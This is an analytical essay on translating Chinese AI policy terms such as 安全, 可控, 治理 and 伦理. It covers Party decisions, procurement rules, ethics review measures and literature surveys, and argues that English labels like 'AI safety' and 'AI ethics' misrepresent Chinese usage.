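| 公共安全 | public security |
| 大安全大应急框架 | overall safety and emergency response framework |
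| 安全生产 | workplace safety |
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity |
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity |
| 人工智能安全 | the safety of artificial intelligence |

The translators mostly followed English usage. The usual English word is "cybersecurity" rather than "cybersafety", and biologists already use both "biosafety" and "biosecurity". "AI safety" was also a familiar English phrase by 2024, so the translators may have used it without thinking about extreme risk.

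The clause's position is better evidence. It appears in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph about public security. It follows disaster relief, workplace accidents, food, drugs and biological threats, and is in the same sentence as cybersecurity. Sheehan concluded that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

That is a reasonable inference, but it depends on the context, because the same decision uses 安全 in quite different senses elsewhere. The official study guide, partly available in English as CSIS Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, explains that the 安全 of supply chains in the decision means that they should keep working when foreign governments try to block them.

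The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) went further than Sheehan and called the clause "a reference to the technology's potential to endanger humans". Under that headline, readers will think of extinction, but the drafters put the clause in the same paragraph as contaminated food, which also endangers humans.

The Party then published commentaries, which Sheehan read for clues. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. Job losses also have little in common with epidemics, so the explainer doesn't fit the disaster reading well either.

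A later opinion article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to Western concerns. In Sheehan's translation, it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Sheehan doesn't give the Chinese, but if the first phrase was 前沿安全技术, it could equally mean "cutting-edge security technology", with no reference to frontier AI. The mention of large models is stronger evidence of overlap, since Western researchers worry about that kind of system.

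Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI reported in a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the AI section of the study materials referred favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI Safety Summits and some American safety standards. The Party's writers clearly knew the foreign debate. But the summits concentrated on frontier models, while the European law also covers everyday uses such as hiring, so the references don't narrow down the clause's meaning much. Sheehan called the overall picture mixed.

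### Does the clause cover generated content?

Sheehan was much firmer that the clause doesn't refer to the Party's concerns about what generative AI produces. He wrote that "we can say with confidence" that it doesn't, because the decision deals with those concerns in a separate section.

The CPC Central Committee addresses generative AI separately, in the chapter on culture, where a paragraph about managing the internet calls for better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). The surrounding sentences concern online content and public opinion. If the drafters had thought of AI 安全 mainly as censorship, this would have been the natural place for it.

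Colville missed this separation between the two clauses and presented the oversight system as part of the effort to manage generative AI.

Sheehan is still more confident than his evidence warrants. Because the Party decision has a separate clause on generative AI, content probably wasn't the main subject of the 安全 clause, but two clauses in such a decision can overlap. The generative AI clause contains neither 安全 nor any list of risks. The topic nearest the 安全 clause is cybersecurity, which in China includes content. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to stop banned information from spreading, and the CAC handles both cybersecurity and content.

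The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the decision with Xinhua on August 12, 2024, two weeks before Sheehan's article came out. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he said that China would maintain "safety/security bottom lines" through standards for testing and emergency response. He also promised to prevent AI from leaking personal information, generating fake information and violating intellectual property. Xinhua's English report of the interview, *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), used the phrase "security control". Because fake information is generated content, Zhuang's remarks make it harder to rule out that the 安全 clause covers content. They don't show that it does, however, because he was talking about internet governance and may have had the generative AI clause in mind.

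TC260 tied the framework it released that September to the Global AI Governance Initiative, as Concordia AI reported, and not to the plenum decision. The framework is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even though it includes ideological security and Colville treated it as a first look at the new oversight system.

The 2024 texts suggest that the Central Committee wanted an oversight system for AI 安全, treated it mainly as public safety, and left the list of risks open. A rule that cited the clause and named the risks would be much stronger evidence than the order of items in a paragraph.

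Officials' next steps fit that broader reading. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that AI safety appeared in government plans for public safety and emergencies early in 2025. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, which are measures for disasters. ChinaTalk judged his wording much more specific than the plenum's.

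But later that year, legislators wrote AI into national law by amending the Cybersecurity Law. Singh (2025), in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*, discussed the amendment in the context of growing concern about misinformation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported the revised law alongside a new standard for responding to AI emergencies.

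## Translating 可控 and 治理

In April 2025, Xi called for risk monitoring and emergency response to AI, and for ensuring "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". "Controllability" translates 可控. Xi also uses 可控 earlier in Xinhua's official summary of the session, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), where he says he wants China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI hardware and software that are 自主可控.

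Like "controllable" in English, 可控 doesn't show who controls what, or against what danger. The chip passage fairly clearly means that China should control its own chips and software, so that foreigners can't cut them off or interfere with them. In the passage on risk, what should be controlled is AI itself. Xi doesn't say who should control it, and the best clues to the danger are the nearby words "early warning" and "emergency response".

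CSET translates 自主可控 as "autonomously controllable". That is defensible word for word, but in a sentence about AI it may suggest a machine that controls itself. DigiChina prefers "independent" or "indigenous" for 自主, and explains it as "independent of problematic foreign dependencies or interference". In China Leadership Monitor, Ding noted the same difficulty with China's slogan of 自主 innovation, which translators have called "self-directed", "independent" and "indigenous".

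Specialists who read the April 2025 summary for DigiChina connected "controllable" to different problems. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, paired "controllability" with "self-reliance" and linked both to American chip controls. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI treated "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a statement about AI safety. Passages in the speech support both readings. But CSET's English translation uses the noun "controllability" only in the passage on risk, so a reader who looked up Neville's word would find the passage that supports Wagner and Zhou.

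### Control over foreign technology

Regulators used a similar phrase, 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), in the procurement rules of the 2010s. Rules for banks called for 75% of their information technology to meet this standard by 2019. Suppliers of some products apparently had to disclose their source code, use "controllable" supply chains and do research in China, according to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015), a law firm's summary of American objections.

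A December 2014 annex made the national meaning explicit. Firewalls and wireless network equipment counted as 安全可控 only if Chinese citizens or organisations controlled the intellectual property, as the Taiwanese trade-law newsletter 經貿法訊 (2015) explained. China suspended the rules in April 2015 after a foreign backlash. Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*, citing Reuters, later reported that the banking regulator had summoned Cisco, IBM and Microsoft to discuss reviving the rules.

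The concern went beyond foreign ownership. In February 2017 the CAC published draft rules for reviewing technology bought by government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China* lists the risks that "secure and controllable" products had to avoid. These risks, any of which could also arise with a Chinese supplier, included outsiders taking over or interrupting a product and suppliers misusing customers' data or exploiting customers' dependence on them.

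The final rules, which twelve agencies issued in April 2020, show why counting a word is a poor way to follow a policy. A 2019 draft had stressed 安全可控. DigiChina pointed out that the final version replaced it in Article 1 with "supply chain security". But Article 9 required reviewers to consider illegal control of infrastructure, and supply disruptions "due to political, diplomatic, and trade factors". A search for 可控 could therefore wrongly suggest that regulators had become less worried about foreign control. A CAC official denied that the aim was to discriminate against foreign products.

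The national meaning is still in use. In March 2026, Xinhua's *China's resolute tech self-reliance quest* described "home-grown, controllable core technologies" as an answer to a foreign "tech blockade". A passage like this is about who can withhold chips, and doesn't show whether its author worries that an AI system might disobey people.

### Control over services and content

The Chinese state also controls what AI services show their users. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the CAC made companies register their algorithms and label generated content, and required recommendation systems to promote "positive energy" and socialist values. Officials worried that personalised feeds would displace the stories the Party wanted people to see.

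An analyst can find this evidence in the duties the rules impose, without relying on the word 可控. The rules also pushed platforms to let users turn recommendations off, which gives users some control. Singer and Sheehan still conclude that control of content was the main priority between 2020 and late 2022. Their conclusion is about the CAC's rules in those years and doesn't show what an engineer or a Party leader means by 可控 in another text.

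### "Safe/secure, reliable and controllable"

The most common phrase containing 可控 in Chinese AI policy is 安全、可靠、可控, "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". It appears as early as the 2017 AI development plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Chinese diplomats later used a longer version that added fairness in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office.

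| Date | Text | What should be controllable | Nearby concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan | The development of AI | Jobs, privacy, economic security, social stability |
| October 2018 | Xi at a Politburo session | AI | The people's interests, national security |
| June 2019 | Expert committee's governance principles | AI | Healthy and sustainable development |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI technologies | Risk prevention, shared standards |
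| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | The development and application of AI | Safety, ethics |
| April 2025 | Xi at a Politburo session | AI | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

Sheehan reads Party leaders' earlier uses of the term as being about "national security and sovereign control over AI", not about whether the systems were technically safe. The 2018 session supports the national security part, which Xi mentioned in the same sentence as the term. The evidence for sovereign control is less direct, because Xi's call for core AI technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands", in DigiChina's translation, comes two paragraphs earlier. The 2017 plan fits Sheehan's reading less well, because the paragraph containing the term also mentions jobs and privacy.

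The translation of 安全 can also suggest a change that isn't in the Chinese. DigiChina translated Xi's call for 安全 AI as "secure" in 2018 and as "safe" in its 2025 forum, although he used the same word both times. An English report on the Chinese news site DBW had already used "safe" in 2018.

The science ministry's expert committee gave 可控 a more technical meaning in 2019. Under a heading that DigiChina translates as "Secure/safe and controllable", the committee called for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable and reliable, easier to audit and trace, and harder to tamper with. These are properties engineers can work on. The committee didn't say who would do the auditing, so the controller could be a company, a customer or a regulator.

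### "Always under human control"

Near the beginning of the ministry's Chinese text, the Global AI Governance Initiative uses the familiar formula, listing 可控性 ("controllability") among four qualities that AI technologies should have. Several paragraphs later, it makes a much more explicit demand, calling on 研发主体 (the organisations that research and develop AI) to 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control").

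In the later sentence, humans control AI and developers must make sure that they do, which clears up most of the ambiguity in 可控. The neighbouring requirements are also technical. Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, and build systems that people can review and trace. The Initiative also objects to countries disrupting the AI supply chain, but in a separate paragraph that doesn't use 可控.

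The sentence doesn't describe a machine escaping its makers, and it doesn't say which humans should be in charge. A censor who can shut the system down would fit its wording. The Initiative is a diplomatic proposal and carries no penalty for developers who ignore it. Still, Sheehan is right to treat the phrase as a step beyond the old formula. The expert committee had already used the phrase in 2021, and it gained the top leadership's backing when Xi introduced the Initiative two years later.

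An analyst who quotes the 2018 formula as proof that Xi feared rogue AI credits him with a demand he did not make publicly until 2023. Wagner and Zhou come close to this mistake when they cite the formula as an early mention of AI safety. They are more careful about the 2025 speech, noting that Xi named no technology or scenario and calling it plausible but unconfirmed that extreme risks were on the agenda.

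It would be just as wrong to read every later 可控 as censorship. In the 2024 People's Daily article that Sheehan translated, "controllability" describes large models themselves. Xi's demand in 2025 followed a list of measures for detecting and responding to danger. Neither passage rules out control of content, because a developer might well call a chatbot controllable when it avoids forbidden subjects. But an analyst who reads the term that way needs evidence in the surrounding text, such as a reference to public opinion or prohibited information.

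### What 治理 covers

治理 is harder to define than 可控, because its usual translation, "governance", is vague in English as well. In the doctoral dissertation *Development of the Concept of Governance in China*, Yan Liu (2021) explains that 治 can mean "to cure" and 理 "to put in order". Older uses of 治理 include running a country and taming the Yellow River. In the early 1980s, writers in Chinese legal journals discussed the "comprehensive governance" (综合治理) of public order, and one article's title presented this as inseparable from severe punishment of criminals.

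In the 1990s, Chinese scholars had to find a Chinese word for the English "governance". Yan Liu describes a 1995 essay that used 治道, roughly "the way of governing". Two years later the political scientist Xu Yong argued for 治理, a word officials had long used for administration and control. It is now the usual translation.

The two meanings still compete. *Policy Connotations and Content System of Social Governance in China* (Liu Lihui, 2018), published by a State Council think tank, contrasts them. In Western theory, as Liu describes it, governance means coordination among independent bodies, of which the government is only one. In Chinese policy it mainly means "state governance" led by the Party. Companies and citizens may take part, but that "doesn't mean 'decentralization'".

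Other authors put more weight on participation. In 2013 the Party replaced "social management" with "social governance" (社会治理) in a major decision. *From social management to social governance* (He, 2016) connects the new term with Chinese academics' calls for state and society to manage public affairs together. Human Rights Watch (2017) notes that the term covers welfare, services and cooperation with non-governmental organisations as well as control.

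These accounts are partly compatible, since a charity can run a service without having a say in policy. For a Party document, Liu Lihui's account is the safer starting point because it describes how the Party uses the word. Decoding China's *Good Governance*, an entry in a dictionary of official Chinese terms, reaches a similar conclusion about 善治 ("good governance"). In Party usage, the term mainly means delivering growth, services and order, while the United Nations and the European Union also include civic participation and civil rights. As an example, the entry notes that supporters of Hong Kong's National Security Law hailed it as a step towards good governance.

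AI documents use 治理 in almost its whole range of meanings. In its 2019 "governance principles", the expert committee asked developers and users for self-discipline and set no penalties. In the 2017 plan, by contrast, the State Council wanted to use AI to detect "group cognition and psychological changes", and so improve "social governance" and help maintain stability. In 2018, Xi also called for combining AI with social governance and using it in public security. In both of these texts, 治理 means using AI to govern society. Someone searching English translations for "AI" and "governance" would find them alongside texts about governing AI.

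### "Governance", "regulation" and "management"

The topic of the April 2025 session was 加强人工智能发展和监管. The first part means "strengthen the development of AI", and the last word is 监管, not 治理. Translators have treated it in three ways:

- CSIS Interpret: China, like CSET, has "supervision".
- Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* has "regulation".
- Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, has "governance" in her comment for DigiChina.

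监管 combines words for supervising and managing, and normally refers to oversight by an authority. "Regulation" will lead readers to expect new rules, while "supervision" suggests officials watching companies, perhaps under existing rules. "Governance" is the weakest of the three translations because it could mean little more than a set of principles. Translating 监管 as "governance" also hides a distinction in the summary, where Xi separately speaks of taking the initiative in AI "development and governance".

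The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for 敏捷治理 and 分类分级管理, which the official English translates as "agile governance" and "tiered and category-based management". Translating 敏捷治理 as "agile regulation" would lead readers to expect a government to rewrite its rules quickly. "Agile management" would sound like advice to companies on running their projects. In the 2019 principles, 敏捷治理 covered looking for risks early and improving management as the technology developed, which could involve both governments and companies.

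"Management" can mislead in the other direction, by making a binding rule sound like routine administration. Singer and Sheehan call the CAC's 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms a "Regulation" and its 2023 rule on generative AI "Interim Measures for the Management of" such services. Both rules bind companies, and both Chinese titles contain 管理 ("management"), but an English reader could easily conclude from the names that the later rule is weaker.

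### Testing a sentence

The same checks work for 可控 and 治理. An analyst should find the grammatical subject and object, look at the neighbouring terms, and ask what duty the sentence imposes and on whom. It is best to work from the Chinese text, because Chinese authors often leave out the subject and translators supply one. In the Initiative, for example, the "we" who "should" implement agile governance comes from an introductory line, 我们倡议 ("we propose"), rather than the sentence itself.

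The invented purchasing notice told firms to ensure that AI is 安全可控. Firms have to act, but the control could belong to their own staff, the customer or the state. If the next lines mention source code and foreign suppliers, "secure and controllable" is a fair translation, with a note that the concern is control over the product. If they mention human override and unpredictable behaviour, the translator can write "safe and controllable" and explain that people should be able to control the system. If the translator has only this sentence, they should keep 可控 in brackets and say that it is unclear who should have control and what the danger is.

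The Initiative uses 敏捷治理 alongside risk testing and tiered management, in a sentence that names no regulator or penalty. "Agile governance (敏捷治理)" is a better translation than "regulation", which would lead readers to expect both.

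## 伦理 and the division between AI ethics and AI safety

敏捷治理 (agile governance) also appears in the Ethical Norms for AI (新一代人工智能伦理规范), which the science ministry's expert committee published in 2021. An analyst sorting Chinese texts into English categories could file the Norms under governance because of that phrase, under ethics because of their title, or under AI safety because they require human control. All three labels fit, because 伦理 in Chinese policy covers much more than the bias and unfairness that English-speaking AI researchers associate with "ethics".

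### Ethics as something a committee reviews

Chinese has two common words for ethics or morality. In *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Jiang (2025) explains that 道德 tends to refer to personal conduct and beliefs, and 伦理 to the standards of a group or institution. This institutional sense fits the usual policy term, 科技伦理 ("the ethics of science and technology"), which involves committees, application forms and deadlines.

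The law firm Han Kun told clients in October 2023 that Chinese ethics review had concentrated on the life sciences and medicine until AI and gene editing drew regulators' attention to research in general. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the top-level text, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (English version from CSET, 2025), in March 2022. Han Kun found the early texts too general to apply.

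More practical rules followed in autumn 2023 and are available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Ten bodies issued them, including the ministries of science, industry and agriculture, the health commission and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. The Chinese text requires review of research that involves human participants, personal data or laboratory animals. It also covers other research that could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive areas.

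The nearest English equivalent is the research ethics committee of a hospital or university. When such a committee reviews a drug trial, it asks whether the patients have given informed consent and whether the drug might kill them. Both questions are a normal part of ethics review in medicine. But a reader who knows "ethics" mainly from debates about AI may see "AI ethics review" in a Chinese title and expect only checks for discrimination.

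### The 2018 white paper

Chinese authors combined the two subjects well before the review system reached AI. In 2018 more than 30 companies and academic bodies wrote a white paper on AI standards for the Standards Administration of China. Ding translated part of it for DigiChina as *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018). One section is titled "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues".

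The passage on safety begins with systems that make decisions without further human instructions, the consequences of which their designers may not be able to predict. The drafters compare AI with nuclear technology and find AI harder to contain in one respect, because people with the right skills can build it anywhere without expensive infrastructure. They argue that because traditional controls won't work, regulators have to make sure AI meets ethical requirements to achieve public safety.

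They also want AI's design goals to match the interests and morals of most humans, so that a system makes fairly safe decisions even in unfamiliar conditions. English-speaking safety researchers call this "alignment".

The passage on ethics covers university admissions software that learns from past decisions to discriminate, but also hazards that arise when several AI systems work together. The privacy passage includes a warning about officials misusing citizens' data. The trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to save in an accident, appears later in the paper as an illustration of user safety.

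The white paper distinguished safety, ethics and privacy, giving each its own heading, but it treated ethics as a means of achieving safety rather than as a rival to it. It had no legal force, and it shows how a large group of standards specialists organised the subject in 2018, not what the leadership feared.

### The human-control norm of 2021

The expert committee's norm on human control carries the heading 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"). It states that humans should have the right to refuse a service that uses AI, leave an interaction with AI whenever they like, and halt an AI system at any time. The same sentence ends with the demand that AI always remain under human control.

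The first two rights protect consumers, and an English-speaking reader would probably class them as ethics. The right to halt a system is closer to safety research on whether an advanced model would resist being switched off. The neighbouring norms concern privacy and fairness, including alternatives for vulnerable people who can't use an AI service.

The Norms are soft law, but local officials have built on them. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau named them as one basis for its guide to ethics review. The bureau extended review to the "management, research and development, supply and use" of AI, the same four activities the expert committee had used to organise the Norms.

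### The 2026 review measures

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies announced rules specifically for AI, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), or "Trial Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of AI Science and Technology". The rules took effect when issued and cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

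In Article 3, the ministries fitted AI into the older system by repeating the five principles of the 2023 measures, such as fairness and reasonable control of risk, and adding 保护隐私安全 ("protect the security of privacy") and 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"). Both additions match headings in the 2021 Norms character for character. In English terms, the first is a principle from AI ethics and the second overlaps with AI safety.

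A project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable committee. The application must describe the algorithms, data and tests, assess the ethical risks, and include plans for monitoring and emergencies. At least five committee members must attend a full review, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

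Article 15 tells the reviewers what to concentrate on:

- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the developers chose their training data sensibly and took steps against bias and 算法压榨 ("algorithmic exploitation").
- Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system is robust in open environments, extreme situations and the presence of interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.
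- Transparency: whether the developers disclose what the system is for, how it works and what could go wrong.
- Accountability: whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage.
- Privacy: whether the developers protect personal data adequately.

The third item names 使用者 ("users") as the people who should be able to control the system, which 可控 usually leaves unspecified. The committee generally checks on an approved project at least once a year, and can suspend or end it if the risks change.

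Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The industry ministry's science and technology department, explaining the measures in the newspaper China Electronics News, listed three kinds: systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. A single list of "ethical" risks therefore includes brain implants, political control and autonomous machines.

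English summaries of the measures tend to lose part of this mixture. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "guideline", which sounds optional, although Article 32 provides for penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Introducing a 2025 draft in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET says that reviewers must confirm that the technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. The final text gives this some support, since it mentions public order and singles out algorithms that mobilise opinion. But anyone who read only CSET's introduction wouldn't expect a committee to ask about biased data or privacy.

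Even a full translation can add a category. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates 保护隐私安全 as "protecting privacy and security". An English reader might count security as a separate principle. In 2021 the expert committee used the same Chinese heading for a norm that dealt only with personal information and data.

Researchers have used 伦理 just as broadly. In April 2025 CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a study that divides AI's "ethical risks" into five types: infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control (失控性风险).

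| Text | Material English readers file under ethics | Material they file under safety |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2018 | Biased admissions software, privacy | Unpredictable autonomous decisions, design goals that don't match human interests |
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Fairness, vulnerable groups, privacy | The right to halt a system, human control |
| CCID study, 2025 | Discrimination, infringement of rights | Loss of control |
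| Review measures, 2026 | Biased data, algorithmic exploitation, privacy | Robustness, user intervention, monitoring, emergency plans |

### What Zhu found under 伦理

The best-known count of what Chinese scholars discuss as AI ethics comes from *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022), by Junhua Zhu of the University of Turku in Finland. Zhu searched CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals, for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics"), limiting the search to 2011–2020 and to journals in a leading social science index.

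The search produced 328 hits, of which 289 were from 2020, 36 from 2019 and three from earlier years. Zhu discarded 55 articles after checking titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 11 after reading them in full. Zhu then coded the remaining 262 line by line for the issues they raised, and an article could raise several.

| Issue | Count |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Equality | 95 |
| Human agency, including the singularity | 88 |
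| Responsibility | 58 |
| Security | 50 |

The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control what follows. Zhu's category of 88 Chinese articles also covers whether someone can marry an AI and whether a machine can be a moral agent, so the count doesn't show how many raised concerns about the singularity. Still, questions about humanity's place in a world of very capable machines came up almost as often as privacy, in articles that would be classified as ethics in a title search.

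The security category is mixed too. Most of it concerned malfunctions when people and AI interact, but nearly half of the coded passages had a national security theme, such as an arms race or hostile powers spreading deepfakes.

Zhu warned that searching only for 伦理 could miss authors who discuss the same concerns under 治理. The same must be true of authors who write 安全. So the 262 articles show what authors discussed when they used the word 伦理, but not how much attention Chinese scholars as a whole gave to any problem.

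The choice of index created another gap. Only seven of the articles had an author from the hard sciences, and Zhu concluded that computer scientists and engineers were missing from the Chinese discussion of AI ethics. That may be right, but a search of social science journals would find few engineers even if many were writing about AI ethics elsewhere.

Almost all of the articles also date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, so an analyst who cites Zhu for what Chinese scholars think now is using evidence from a very different period. The set is incomplete even for those years, because some journals uploaded articles late. The same search returned 332 hits in July 2021 and many more in January 2022.

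### A larger and newer comparison

Jiang set out to extend Zhu's work to 2024, add science journals and compare China with the European Union. The thesis covers 844 papers from Chinese institutions and 598 from EU institutions. Jiang gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each paper and a list of topics, and asked it to answer yes or no for each topic.

Autonomy and privacy were common concerns in both regions. The Chinese papers put more emphasis on security and "uncontrollability", meaning AI behaviour that humans can't understand or control, while the European papers put more on transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Chinese authors in science journals also discussed "severe harms" more often after 2019. Jiang defines these to include physical and psychological harm and autonomous weapons.

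If these results hold, Chinese papers about 伦理 contain more of what English speakers call safety than European papers about ethics do. The difference could come entirely from how each community labels the topic, so it doesn't show that Chinese researchers worry more about losing control of AI. Jiang searched the European literature for "artificial intelligence ethics", and a European who studies loss of control may well publish under "AI safety" and never mention ethics.

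The finding on security has a more basic problem. The model was given the topic as "Security" for the European papers and as 安全性, which can also mean safety, for the Chinese ones. It could therefore count a paper about accidents as covering the topic if the paper was Chinese but not if it was European. Jiang gave the model the topic names without their definitions and acknowledges that this may have caused misunderstandings.

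Some of the groups were also very small. The finding that Chinese science authors became more interested in severe harms is based on comparing 125 papers from 2020 to 2024 with only 14 from the previous five years.

To check the model, Jiang labelled 78 papers by hand and calculated F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses a topic or reports one that isn't there. Jiang considered a score of 0.65 good, and 72.8% of the scores reached it. But the scores for the two groups of recent Chinese papers, from social science and from science journals, were among the lowest, with averages of 0.38.

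Jiang then multiplied each "yes" by the share of correct answers for that topic and group, and kept it if the result was at least 0.5. This can't remove individual mistakes, because it keeps every "yes" for a topic and group if the model was right at least half the time, and otherwise changes them all to "no".

Jiang searched for both 伦理 and 道德, which is an improvement on Zhu, but not for 治理 or 安全. The thesis is a useful sign that loss of control is a regular topic in Chinese writing on AI ethics. Its rankings of the two regions are too unreliable to quote without these qualifications.

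### Two ways to miscount

Suppose an analyst sorts documents by title to find out whether Chinese institutions care about catastrophic risk. The documents include the four texts in the first table and a July 2026 report from a Fudan University institute for the ethics of science and technology. The report, by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, is titled 超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对 (roughly "Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). Four of these five titles contain 伦理 and none contains 安全.

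The analyst could mistakenly count the four "ethics" titles as evidence that Chinese institutions care only about present harms, although the Fudan report has superintelligence in its title and CCID lists loss of control. The analyst could also see no "AI safety" titles and wrongly conclude that nobody is worried about catastrophe. Both mistakes come from assuming that Chinese documents follow the English division, with present harms under "ethics" and catastrophe under "safety".

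It is easy to overcorrect and read concern about catastrophic risk into rules on 伦理. None of the 37 articles of the 2026 measures mentions extinction, weapons or a model escaping its developers' control. A committee could apply the questions about robustness and intervention to a warehouse robot. Human intervention can also be a way to protect workers from exploitation. Geopolitechs describes audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms that require a way for humans to override the algorithm for this purpose.

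Officials promoting the review system have mostly talked about present harms as well. In its explanation, the industry ministry named algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as increasingly prominent risks. A month later, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. The measures are good evidence that the ministries want people to be able to intervene in AI systems, but not that they had superintelligence in mind.

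A better method would count passages instead of titles. The analyst would search the full texts for 伦理, 治理, 安全, 可控 and 失控, and record what harm each passage describes, who might suffer it and on what scale. The analyst would count "Users must be able to stop the system" separately from "AI could threaten human survival". If a search of a large and varied collection found almost nothing about catastrophe, that would be real evidence of low concern.

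### Mixed documents, divided people?

Chinese documents that combine ethics and safety can't show that China has avoided the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers, because Western institutions write such documents too. The European Union's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* put human oversight and "technical robustness and safety" beside privacy and fairness. Chinese authors knew the guidelines well, and Zhu counted 40 references to them. Yet such documents haven't prevented the split between the two fields that Roytburg and Miller measured.

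Official documents often come from large groups, and each member may add a paragraph on its own subject. More than 30 organisations contributed to the 2018 white paper. Different people could have written the passages on safety and ethics without reading each other's research.

Chinese ministries also divide the work. Under Article 29 of the 2026 measures, the science ministry coordinates oversight of 科技伦理 in general and the industry ministry leads on AI. The CAC guided TC260's safety framework. The CAC's Party counterpart helped write the 2025 draft of the ethics measures, so the two systems are connected. But Article 26 lets projects skip the second expert review if they already go through official registration or approval for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, provided that process covers ethics. This saves companies duplicate paperwork, but it may also mean that the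 ethics experts never see some of the most capable models.

Training and funding could divide researchers in the same way. Lu and Cui (2022), in *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China*, complained that Chinese work on AI ethics had become detached from practice. The two worked in a school of Marxism and a philosophy department, with grants from the National Social Science Fund. Engineers studying robustness usually apply to other funders and publish in other journals. One article can't establish a pattern, but it illustrates how two groups could use the same word and have little contact with each other.

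Even within the literature on 伦理, Zhu found a division resembling the English one between AI ethics and AI safety. Some scholars wrote about making existing algorithms follow accepted principles, and others wrote about artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. But Zhu sorted arguments and didn't examine whether the people making them worked together.

There are also signs of contact. The Fudan report lists advisers from philosophy, electronics standards, data science and engineering. In 2023 a research group on AI ethics review at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a general AI law, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, arranged the translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The 2026 measures require ethics committees to include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. These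 contacts are fairly weak evidence of a shared community, because an adviser may have done no more than agree to be listed, and people can sit on a committee together without changing what they study.

### How to test for two communities

Co-authorship is the easiest thing to measure. A Chinese version of Roytburg and Miller's study would gather papers using all the relevant Chinese terms, classify authors by the problems they work on, and see who writes with whom. It would have to include papers in English, since many Chinese computer scientists publish at international conferences and CNKI alone would miss that work. Matching names across the two scripts would take some care, because many different Chinese names become "Yi Zhang" in English.

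The analyst would also have to allow for the size of each group. Jiang's first search found 2,181 Chinese papers in social science journals and 158 in science journals. If authors from two groups of those proportions chose partners at random, about 87% of partnerships would be within one group. A Chinese figure as high as the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found in English would therefore not be enough to show a division. To show one, the analyst would have to find that authors cross between the groups less often than chance would predict.

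Citations can show contact between people who never write together. If papers on discrimination and papers on loss of control regularly cite each other, their authors at least know each other's arguments. Citing the same official document is much weaker evidence, because many Chinese authors have reason to cite the expert committee's principles whatever their subject. Similarly, 37 of the references in Zhu's collection were to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

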